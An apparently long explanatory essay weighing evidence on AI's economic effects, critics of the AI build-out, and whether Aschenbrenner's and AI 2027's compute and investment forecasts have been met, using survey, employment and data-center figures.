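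To estimate the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged two early experiments, one on writing and one on customer service, and got a 27% saving in labor. Labor makes up about 57% of the cost of the tasks, so the total cost falls by about 15%. Multiplying 15% by 4.6% gives about 0.7%, close to the 0.66% he published as an upper bound for the whole decade, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. He considered even this too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are unusually easy for AI.

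The table varies his inputs and keeps labor's share of costs at 57% throughout.

| Assumption | Tasks exposed | Exposed tasks worth automating | Labor saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Twice the saving | 20% | 23% | 54% | 1.4% |
| Twice the exposure | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.4% |
| All exposed tasks worth automating | 20% | 100% | 27% | 3.1% |
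| AI does all exposed tasks with no labor | 20% | 100% | 100% | 11% |

Doubling any input doubles the estimate, so the least certain input matters most, and that looks to be the 23%. It comes from research on computer vision, where a firm may have to pay for a custom system to recognize its own products or defects. A general-purpose chatbot needs far less setup. If nearly all exposed tasks turn out to be worth automating, the estimate rises more than fourfold, even if AI does not improve.

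*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies Acemoglu's formula with different inputs and gets a gain of 20% over the decade, 28 times the original estimate. It reports experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8%. The calculation keeps Acemoglu's 20% and 57%, drops the test of profitability, and replaces the 27% saving with a projected productivity effect of 175%.

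That overstates the case. Nobody can save more than 100% of a cost, so the 175% must mean extra output per hour. Work that took 100 hours would then take 36, a saving of 64%. With that saving, the formula would give about 7%. Restoring Acemoglu's 23% would lower that to 1.7%.

As the last row of the table shows, even if AI did every exposed task with no human labor, productivity would rise only 11% in ten years, because the other 80% of tasks wouldn't change. This is far short of explosive growth. A much larger effect would require more tasks to become exposed, which is plausible, since the 20% figure dates from the time of GPT-4. The exposed share also depends on how exposure is defined. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which uses the same framework, counts a whole job as exposed if AI could automate at least half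 of its activities.

Otherwise the growth has to come from something the formula omits. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. The formula counts savings on work people already do and has no term for new products or faster science. This is a fair objection to his paper's title but a weaker one to his estimate, which may still be a reasonable guess at what office software alone will contribute.

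### Reasons to expect faster adoption

Optimists reply that AI doesn't require a new factory floor because it runs on phones and computers that people already own, which is how ChatGPT could gain its billion or so weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment removes one step, but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. They may be underestimating the effect. A factory owner had to pay for a new building before finding out whether the new layout worked, whereas an office can try a new way of using AI and drop it the next day. Such quick trials should shorten the search for better ways of working, even if a large firm still needs years to adopt what it finds.

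The blogger theahura (2026) gives a more radical reply in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, including manage other AIs. If it can, AI might spread without existing firms adapting, because new firms could organize themselves around it from the start and take their customers. This would be quickest in software and slowest in fields such as medicine, where a new firm needs licenses and insurance before it can treat anyone.

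Others dispute the label "normal technology" more than the prediction of slow adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that change can be slow and still be unlike anything earlier technologies brought. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects a compounding revolution that could take a century. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (September 2026), Lambert called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life".

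Finally, AI that does research might speed up its own application by designing better products or finding ways around the obstacles. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews economic models in which research steps that are hard to automate become bottlenecks and limit the gain. It also describes a model with runaway growth despite bottlenecks, if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

The evidence so far varies by the kind of task. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading AI developers. But when Kapoor and colleagues had agents carry out open-ended AI research, where no automatic test can measure the quality of the work, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Reorganizing a hospital is similarly open-ended. The models improve every few months, though, and the team plans to repeat the experiment regularly.

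### What firms report

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI in the previous two. In September 2023, 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% had, according to the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026, in *AI and Employment*). The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the figure and means that later results can't be directly compared with earlier ones.

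The share of firms reporting AI use on the new question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In health care and social assistance, a heavily regulated sector, it rose from 18.1% to 27.6%, slightly above the average. The figure was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, in a chart from the programmer Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). A year earlier, a widely shared chart of the same survey had seemed to show large companies losing interest in AI.

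These are fast increases, but the question does not distinguish a firm where one person asked a chatbot for help with a letter from a firm that has rebuilt itself around AI.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. That is far above the Census figure, probably in part because the Census sample includes so many tiny businesses. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

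In a 40-hour week that is just under 4% of working time. Narayanan's slides use older figures for the American workforce, which put the share at 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He translates this into a rise in labor productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The higher number for executives doesn't prove that use has grown, because the two groups aren't the same, but both shares are small.

Effects on the business were smaller still. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firm in the previous three years. When the Census Bureau asked firms about jobs between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% reported that AI had increased their total employment, 2.0% that it had reduced it and 95.7% that it had made no difference. Tabarrok notes that the answers had been almost the same two years before.

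These results fit the skeptics' case, since widespread use with little measurable effect is what we would expect if AI followed the path of electrification. But the answers cover past years, when the tools were much weaker. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. That productivity gain is double what Acemoglu's inputs give for ten years, although the two aren't directly comparable, because executives may have been thinking of output per worker. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

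### Young workers

Small changes in total employment can hide large ones for particular groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month, and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do.

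Employment at these firms shows no sign of mass displacement. It grew about 6% overall between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

By contrast, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with their employment in other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

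Some details point toward AI as a cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it for help. Firms also hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, as cautious employers might when adopting a new tool. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so expensive borrowing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

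Other details fit that reading less well. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education each occupation requires. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The pattern is weaker in national surveys than among the ADP firms, which tend to be larger. The three economists call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

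Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that many studies share this design, which combines a score for what AI could do in an occupation with records of who works in it. The score doesn't measure whether a given employer uses AI. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can also mislead, because the adopters may have been growing or shrinking for other reasons.

The pattern also appears outside ADP's records. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites British and American studies that find weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs from 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so it can't explain any weakening before then.

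If AI does explain much of the American gap, firms have adapted quickly in one way. They can leave entry-level posts empty without rebuilding anything, so some workers could be harmed years before the productivity gains arrive. That would not fit either side's account very well, because it combines the speed optimists expect with the harm many critics fear.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. Radiology seemed an ideal target because so much of it is finding patterns in images.

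Ten years later, radiologists are still working. Narayanan's slides cite projections that the profession will grow for decades, and he says this growth doesn't seem to depend on radiologists being better than AI at any known skill. He suspects a job is more than a set of tasks that a machine can take over one by one. The growth projections could turn out to be wrong, as Hinton's prediction did.

A Swedish trial tested AI on one of the tasks, screening for breast cancer. Gommers and colleagues reported the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Doctors screened about 106,000 women, some with the help of AI and others in the usual way, with two radiologists. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown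 that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it can't show that AI would do as well alone. Hinton's defenders can still point out that AI made the screening better and took over nearly half of the reading. A health service that can screen almost twice as many women with the same staff may do so, or it may hire fewer radiologists. Even with a better image-reading model, that choice would depend on budgets, the demand for scans and who is legally responsible for a missed tumor.

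## Critics who ask who benefits from the build-out and who pays

The people who mine the metals for AI, label its training data and live next to its data centers may see little of the profit. Several critics make this their main objection. They argue that the optimistic story leaves out many of the burdens and helps a few companies gain wealth and control. Some also think AI is overrated, but most of their argument would still hold if AI became as powerful as Altman and Amodei expect.

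### Minerals, labor and energy

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology, argued much of this case in *Atlas of AI* (2021), more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. To see what AI is made of, she drove from Silicon Valley to Silver Peak, Nevada, where about 125 people live at the edge of a huge underground lake of lithium brine. A mine pumps the brine into open ponds to evaporate, a step toward producing the lithium in rechargeable batteries.

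Crawford argues that mining has been profitable since antiquity because mine owners don't pay its full costs. Neighbors lose clean water, miners lose their health, and future generations inherit the damage. Economists call such costs externalities, and Crawford finds similar ones all along AI's supply chain. Online workers earn pennies for the small tasks that make AI systems appear intelligent. Warehouse staff must work at a pace set by software. Training large models uses a lot of energy. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2021), she said the book grew out of a two-year project with Vladan Joler that followed the parts of one Amazon Echo speaker from the mines to electronic waste dumps.

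She concludes that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". She also calls it "a registry of power", because only rich institutions can afford to build it at scale, and they build it to serve their own interests.

The harms Crawford describes are real, but it is hard to say how many of them AI causes. She uses the term "AI" for a whole industry, including its politics, labor and culture. Most lithium goes into batteries for cars and other devices, while AI servers run mainly on power from the grid or from turbines. The mine would therefore keep most of its customers if every AI data center closed. Copper is a better example of AI's demand for minerals. The journalist Karen Hao (2025) lists it among the materials for computers, cables and power lines, and every new data center needs all three.

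### Too big to fail

In 2017 Crawford co-founded the AI Now Institute. In its 2025 report, the institute says it thinks AI developers are on their way to becoming "too big to fail", meaning that the collapse of one would hurt so many others that the government would feel forced to rescue it.

Critics argue that AI companies are betting on bigger models making better products, and that the companies will keep the profits if they are right while taxpayers and electricity customers share the losses if they are wrong. AI Now calls public investment in AI infrastructure "at best a hedge, and at worst a subsidy". Politicians have a reason to protect the industry because a collapse in AI would hurt anyone with savings in the stock market. Seven technology companies, most of them heavy spenders on AI, make up more than 30% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Politicians have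 another reason to protect AI because they have declared it a national priority.

The government has helped the build-out. In April 2025 the Department of Energy identified 16 federal sites for quick data center construction, and the White House cited AI's demand for power in an order to expand coal mining. But government help varies in what it costs the public. A tax exemption is a subsidy, while leasing federal land to a developer at full rent is not. The rescue is still a prediction about what officials would do in a crisis.

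The timing of events undermines one of AI Now's examples. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that it could match leading American models with far less computation. AI Now presents OpenAI's Stargate project as a decision to double down despite that news. But according to the report's footnotes, OpenAI announced Stargate on January 21, six days before DeepSeek's success shook the stock market. A project of that size must have been in preparation for months.

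Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, expects governments to rescue the industry and suspects they would do so to keep a tool for surveillance. His precedent is the car, which many people in central Europe regarded as a dangerous toy of the rich until the 1930s. Officials then built highways and dismantled the alternatives until it was almost impossible to live without a car. The example shows how a disliked technology can become hard to refuse, but it is weak evidence of what any government now intends.

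### The uses of hype

In *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, the prologue to her book, Hao compares the leading AI developers to colonial empires, though she says they do not share the empires' open violence. She writes that they take resources that aren't theirs (artists' work, personal data, land and water), rely on badly paid labor, and justify this with talk of progress and the need to beat rivals. She met people in Kenya and Colombia who labeled data in conditions she likens to indentured servitude. Meanwhile, the six largest technology companies gained $8 trillion in market value after ChatGPT's release, and she concludes that the benefits "mostly accrue upward".

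On this view, a company benefits from talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual work a person can, whether or not anyone ever builds it. In January 2025, Hao considered AGI "largely rhetorical" and an excuse for OpenAI to seek more wealth and power.

In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply the same suspicion to frightening forecasts. They describe a meeting in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked each guest for a "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think such numbers let powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while they ignore people AI has already harmed, such as Robert Williams. Detroit police arrested him in front of his young daughters because facial recognition software had matched his driver's license photo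 to a video of someone else.

Their objection applies to Amodei's warnings as well as Andreessen's hopes. It assumes that attention to one danger takes attention away from another. That may be true of a two-hour Senate meeting, but it needn't be true of a legislature. Wrongful arrests would matter just as much even if the larger risk were real.

### How a forecast gathers support

Sociologists have studied these uses of the future for decades. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, propose looking "at" the future instead of "into" it. They set aside whether a prediction is right and ask how people use it to gather resources and coordinate their work. The process goes roughly like this:

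1. Someone with authority describes a technology as likely and valuable.
2. Investors put money in early because they fear missing the gains.
3. Competitors copy the plan, which makes the forecast look more credible.
4. Researchers and students move to where the jobs are, and other approaches lose people.
5. Officials offer land, money or looser rules to secure the promised benefits.
6. The extra resources produce some progress, which supports the next forecast.

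Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They interviewed researchers, surgeons and policymakers, held focus groups with members of the public, and compared current hopes with those of earlier decades. Advocates had promised a convenient supply of organs, but the patient's immune system rejects organs from animals that are too different from humans, and organs from animals that are too similar may transmit diseases. Brown and Michael write that "the past is littered with failed futures". Support for a forecast can pay for research without solving the problem.

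OpenAI's bet on ever larger models is a good example from AI. Hao recounts how Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, Google merged its AI laboratories to catch up, and staff working on drug discovery at the Chinese company Baidu had to give up their chips for a ChatGPT rival. Young scientists adopted the approach to stay employable. The federal sites and the coal order followed in 2025. It's hard to say how much of this the forecasts caused, because ChatGPT was also a working product with a huge audience, and investors had its sales to consider as well as the forecasts.

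*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines essays by Altman and Amodei. Both men say they are not prophets but still prophesy, present powerful AI as the next step in history, and imply that companies like theirs must guide it. Barkett infers from this similarity between competitors that their position in the industry shapes these arguments more than their personalities do. Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett acknowledges that a study of texts can't show whether readers believed them.

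Some promises are also hard to disprove. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises set so far in the future that nobody can check them now, so that investment continues without results. That describes Andreessen's undated thousandfold increase in energy use. It fits Altman less well because he gave a rough timeframe, writing in September 2024 that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days would end in March 2030 and three thousand in December 2032.

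Optimists can reply that a forecast that comes true partly because people believed it has still come true. No large project, including TSMC's factories, could start without some faith in a forecast. This is a good reason not to dismiss self-fulfilling forecasts as false, but it doesn't show that rapid AI progress is inevitable. If that progress depends on the choices of investors, students and officials, they could choose not to support it.

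### Forecasts of collapse

Predictions that the industry will crash work in the same way. If enough lenders expect AI companies to fail, they will charge more or stop lending, and companies that depend on borrowed money may fail as a result. Kayser-Bril cites analysts who calculate that OpenAI could go bankrupt as early as 2027. Bender and Hanna say openly that they want to change behavior, and give their main goal as "to inhibit the next tech bubble".

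Pessimism can also take effect faster than optimism, because investors can withdraw money much sooner than anyone can build a chip factory. But a panic can't undo what has already been built. If a developer went bankrupt, a new owner could still run its data center.

Other warnings may prevent what they predict. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at Davos in 2026 that the boom would end in a bust unless all of society adopted AI, as Patrick Brodie recounts in *AI backlash is growing — and tech execs know it*. Governments that have bet on AI could take this as a reason to promote it, and if enough people then adopted it, there would be no bust. AI Now's warning could worsen the problem it describes, because lenders who believe a company is too big to fail will charge it less interest, which helps it grow.

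### Water and electricity in proportion

Hao originally wrote that a Google data center planned for Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Andy Masley, the head of an effective altruism organization according to Undark (2025), questioned the number. Hao traced the error to a Chilean government document that labeled cubic meters as liters. Read in liters, the document's figure would mean that each of the 88,000 residents used less than a glass of water a day (about 0.16 liters).

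Hao's corrected figure is 1.05 times the residents' use, based on the maximum Google told the government it could draw. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts it at about 0.22 times, or 3% of the municipal system that supplies the city. That implies the site would draw about a fifth of its maximum. Hao sticks with the maximum partly because operators can ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it sought a 48% increase in the Spanish region of Aragon. Masley's figure is probably closer to what the site would use in a normal year, but a town deciding whether to allow the site has good reason to plan for the maximum.

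The industry's water use looks small when measured nationally. Willison (2025) quotes Masley's estimate that American data centers used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, less than 0.2% of the roughly 132 billion gallons the country consumed daily. Most of those data centers served the ordinary internet, not AI. The share will have changed since then, because much of the build-out came later.

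Hao also corrected her description of a global estimate. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027, but researchers at the University of California, Riverside, had projected how much it could withdraw, including water for generating its electricity. A power station may return much of the water it withdraws from a river, whereas water that evaporates is lost to the area.

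*Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) discusses the wider argument that data centers don't use an especially large amount of resources. Their share of global electricity use, around 1.5%, supports that argument. AI Now gives a higher figure for the United States, 4.59% of "all energy", but this is almost certainly a share of electricity, which excludes most of the fuel burned in cars and boilers. The global average, however, doesn't reflect the load on Ireland's grid. Data centers there use 22% of the country's electricity, according to Brodie, and could use nearly 30% by 2028.

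### Facts, values and later progress

Optimists also reply that the benefits may be broad. Rising share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, not what a student gains from a free chatbot, so Hao's $8 trillion doesn't show how the total benefit is divided. If Nordhaus's 2% applied to AI, users would gain far more than shareholders. But that would not raise a Kenyan data worker's pay. Whether benefits to one group justify burdens on another is a value judgment, and the critics' case mixes such judgments with claims that evidence can test.

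| Claim | Kind | What the evidence can settle |
|---|---|---|
| AI's supply chain imposes costs that its developers don't pay (Crawford, Hao) | Empirical | Reporters have documented cases, but AI's share of the mining is unclear |
| Governments would rescue failing AI companies (AI Now Institute, Kayser-Bril) | Prediction | Only a crisis can test it |
| Most of the gains go to the top (Hao) | Empirical | Share prices give part of the answer, but users' gains are harder to measure |
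| A few companies should not control AI's direction (all of these critics) | Value | Data can show how much control they have, but not how much is too much |
| Low-paid data work is exploitation (Hao) | Mostly value | Pay and conditions are facts, but people disagree about what makes a wage unfair |

The critics' claims about AI's abilities have held up worst. Bender and Hanna call the AI project "more fantasy than reality" and point out that supposedly driverless taxis usually need help from remote drivers, according to Publishers Weekly's review of their book, *The AI Con*. By November 2026 Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. The company calculated that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. AI also helped doctors find more tumors with less work in the Swedish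 breast cancer trial. Crawford told MIT Technology Review that AI is just "statistical analysis at scale". Even if that fairly describes how the systems work, it is no longer a reason to expect little from them.

Hao was more careful and allowed that AI might one day raise economic output. Some of her evidence is now old, such as a 2024 survey in which 77% of employees who used AI said it had added to their workload. But the large survey of executives published in 2026 still found little effect on most firms' productivity, so doubts about the economic payoff have held up better than doubts about the technology.

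The point about remote drivers also partly holds, because it concerns hidden labor as well as ability. A taxi can be safe and popular and still need help guiding it from people its passengers never see. The argument about control gets stronger as AI improves, because a product that doesn't work gives a company little power over people.

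## Whether the build-out has kept to the forecast schedule

Most forecasts about the build-out are too vague to check. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, is an exception because it gives figures for 2024, 2026, 2028 and 2030. One series covers the largest training cluster (the biggest group of connected chips that a developer could use to train a single model), and the other covers the AI industry as a whole. The figures are rough extrapolations, so an error of several years would count against the forecast, but an error of a few months hardly would.

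### Aschenbrenner's two series

To project the cluster's size, he extended a past trend in which the compute used to train leading models grew about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) each year. At that rate, the cluster grows tenfold every two years. He also allowed roughly 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a million of them need about 1 gigawatt.

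| Year | Chips in the largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions of dollars | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

He expected investment across the industry to grow more slowly, roughly doubling every year.

| Year | Annual AI investment | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | AI's power use as a share of US electricity production |
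|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5 to 10 million | 1% to 2% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | Tens of millions | 5% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | About 100 million | 20% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | Many hundreds of millions | 100% |

The largest cluster grows faster than the industry, so its share of AI power rises. A 100 MW cluster would have used 1% to 2% of all AI power in 2024, and the largest cluster would use about a fifth by 2030.

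Aschenbrenner also forecast that a large company such as Microsoft or Google could have $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. This assumed that AI revenue would keep doubling about every six months, as OpenAI's had been.

### The position after one year

By June 2025 the industry totals were on track. Aschenbrenner's growth rates implied about $300 billion of investment for the year, and Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft alone planned capital spending of about $320 billion. Some of that money was for ordinary cloud services, but other companies were also spending on AI. Chip shipments were on pace to reach 12 to 16 million, within the 10 to 20 million that a doubling implied.

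AI revenue started well but then fell behind the forecast. Microsoft announced in January 2025 that its AI business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $13 billion a year. Anthropic reached $3 billion in May and OpenAI had reached $10 billion by June, both still well below the $20 billion to $40 billion that doubling every six months implied for December.

The largest cluster also seemed to be behind schedule. Under the forecast, it should have had about 316,000 chips and drawn 316 MW by then. The largest disclosed training jobs used 100,000 to 150,000 chips, and the clusters at Meta and xAI each drew about 150 MW. That power draw is slightly less than half the forecast, a gap of 0.32 orders of magnitude, or nearly eight months of growth at Aschenbrenner's pace.

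Later estimates are more favorable to Aschenbrenner's forecast. Epoch AI now estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle campus already had 398 MW of IT power on June 23, 2025, and computing capacity equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, so the largest site was on schedule. However, fewer chips than forecast were known to be working on one model, and that measure is closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind.

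### The 2026 entries

| Entry | Forecast for 2026 | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at the largest site | 1 million | 1.475 million | Met |
| Power of the largest site | 1 GW | 1.25 GW of IT power | Met |
| Cost of the largest site | Tens of billions of dollars | $36 billion in June | Met |
| Annual investment | $500 billion | $440 billion to $700 billion | Met |
| Chips shipped | Tens of millions | Over 20 million | Probably met |
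| Share of US electricity | 5% | 3% to 6.5% | Roughly met |
| One company's annual AI revenue | $100 billion by mid-2026 | Up to $60 billion in March | Probably late |

The largest site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, now owned by SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. It had 239 MW of IT power in October 2025, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in mid-June, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Cooling and losses bring the June figure to about 1.3 GW. The site passed a million H100-equivalents that month, almost exactly on the schedule in Aschenbrenner's series.

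On a strict reading of the forecast, the cluster entry remains unproven, because it is unclear whether anyone has trained a single model on a million chips. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and Epoch AI points out that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster.

Whether Aschenbrenner's investment forecast is right depends on what counts as AI. The five large technology companies planned to spend at least $700 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025. His figure is right if about 70% of that goes to AI. Using a narrower measure, Epoch AI estimates that American investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $440 billion a year. That estimate leaves out other countries and the rest of the year, when spending was still rising.

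If chip purchases in 2025 equaled 12 million H100s, the low end of the estimates, 75% more spending would buy the equivalent of 21 million in 2026 at the same computing power per dollar. New chips generally provide more computing power per dollar, so the total would probably be higher.

The electricity share is harder to estimate. The 99 sites in the Epoch AI database have a total facility power of 20.4 GW. At 70% of capacity they would draw about 14 GW, just under 3% of the roughly 500 GW that American power plants produce on average. But the database is incomplete. In September, its 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Dividing 14 GW by that share gives 32 GW, or 6.5% of American production, which is a little too high because the database has grown since. Some of these data centers are outside the United States, so AI's share of American electricity must be lower.

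The revenue forecast is the most likely to have been missed. In March 2026, the highest estimates of the leading company's revenue were about $60 billion a year. If that doubled every six months, it would have reached $100 billion in August, a month or two late, and slower growth would have pushed the date back further. The result also depends on how revenue is counted. Microsoft's $13 billion included fees for hosting other companies' models, so a dollar that a customer pays to an AI developer can also count as revenue for the cloud company that hosts the developer's models.

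### The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI overtaking human researchers within about three years. In the accompanying compute forecast, global AI compute grows by a factor of 2.25 each year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to around 100 million by the end of 2027.

At that rate the world would have had 18 million chips at the end of 2025 and 22.5 million by the end of March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold 20.2 million through 2025, and it allows three months for buyers to install them. The forecast was therefore about 10% too low if chips are counted when sold, and about 10% too high if they are counted when installed. Both errors are well within the uncertainty of the data.

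The next year-end figure to check is the forecast of about 41 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The forecast also projected that the leading AI company would have 15% to 20% of the world's compute, or 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents, by the end of 2027. No single site will come close to that by then, so the company would have to spread its compute across many sites.

None of this tests the more dramatic part of the scenario, which concerns what AI would do with the compute.

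### Prospects for 2028

Aschenbrenner's forecasts for chips and power in 2026 both came true, but computing capacity has grown faster than power. Epoch AI found that from August 2024 to May 2026, the record for computing capacity at a single site grew 3.3-fold a year, almost exactly the rate he forecast, while the record for IT power grew only 2.3-fold a year.

Better chips explain most of the difference. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.4, which is roughly the factor by which computing per watt has grown each year. In Aschenbrenner's table, an H100-equivalent needs as much power in 2030 as in 2024, so he was likely to overestimate power if his chip forecast was right.

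Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2028 will probably prove too high on both power and chips, and by more on power. The most powerful site that Epoch AI tracks for that year is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power. The whole facility would use about 2.7 GW, around a quarter of the 10 GW he forecast. OpenAI's site in New Mexico should have more chips, an estimated 5.1 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. That is about half of the 10 million he forecast.

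The three sites due to set power records in 2028 are also half as large as the 2.3-fold trend predicts. Epoch AI fitted a line through the past and planned records together and found growth slowing to 1.5-fold a year, a doubling every 20 months. It treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown. The trend is based on six past records, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own previous record.

A company that broke ground in early 2027 could still open a record site in 2028 if it worked as quickly as the builders of Colossus 2. They began clearing land beside an existing building at the end of February 2025, and Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of facility power less than 16 months later.

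Projections have also been revised downward. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected computing capacity to stall at the level of Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, then return to trend when two much larger sites opened. One was a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, projected to have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents. On October 30 Epoch cut that projection to 2.25 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

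Developers might make up some of the difference by linking sites. The New Mexico campus and another OpenAI site in Shackelford County, Texas, should together have about 8.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, close to Aschenbrenner's figure. So far, companies have trained across several campuses only at smaller scales.

A single 10 GW campus is planned, but it is years behind Aschenbrenner's schedule. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on the campus, at a former uranium processing plant in Ohio, in August 2026. The first 800 MW should start up in 2028, when Aschenbrenner expected a 10 GW cluster, and construction should continue through 2032. The 10 GW figure refers to new energy infrastructure, so the chips will receive less. Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2030 would require ten such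 campuses, all finished two years before this one.

### Stargate

In January 2025, at the White House with President Trump, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank pledged to invest $500 billion in Stargate, a project to build 10 GW of American data centers over four years. That September, OpenAI (2025) announced five sites in addition to the flagship in Abilene, Texas, which it said brought the planned total to nearly 7 GW. It also said the partners would secure the full 10 GW by the end of the year, "ahead of schedule".

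A goal to "secure" is easier to meet than a goal to "build", because a company can sign a lease or choose a site years before any chips run there. OpenAI also uses the name Stargate loosely. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the sites Oracle was developing apparently fell outside the joint venture with SoftBank, although OpenAI called them Stargate sites too.

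By April 2026 the project had seven American sites, with plans for more than 9 GW by 2029. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) compares that to New York City's peak demand. The table shows facility power and plans as of that month.

| Site | Planned power | Construction began | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | Q4 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
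| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Q4 2025 | Unknown |

Only Abilene was running, and outsiders had trouble telling how much of it. Epoch first estimated that four of its eight buildings were operating, with 0.6 GW of facility power. The third and fourth buildings looked finished in satellite images from March, but a building can look complete from above while technicians are still installing and testing the equipment inside. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW of IT power was operational, which meant only two buildings were running. Epoch halved its estimate to 0.3 GW the next day.

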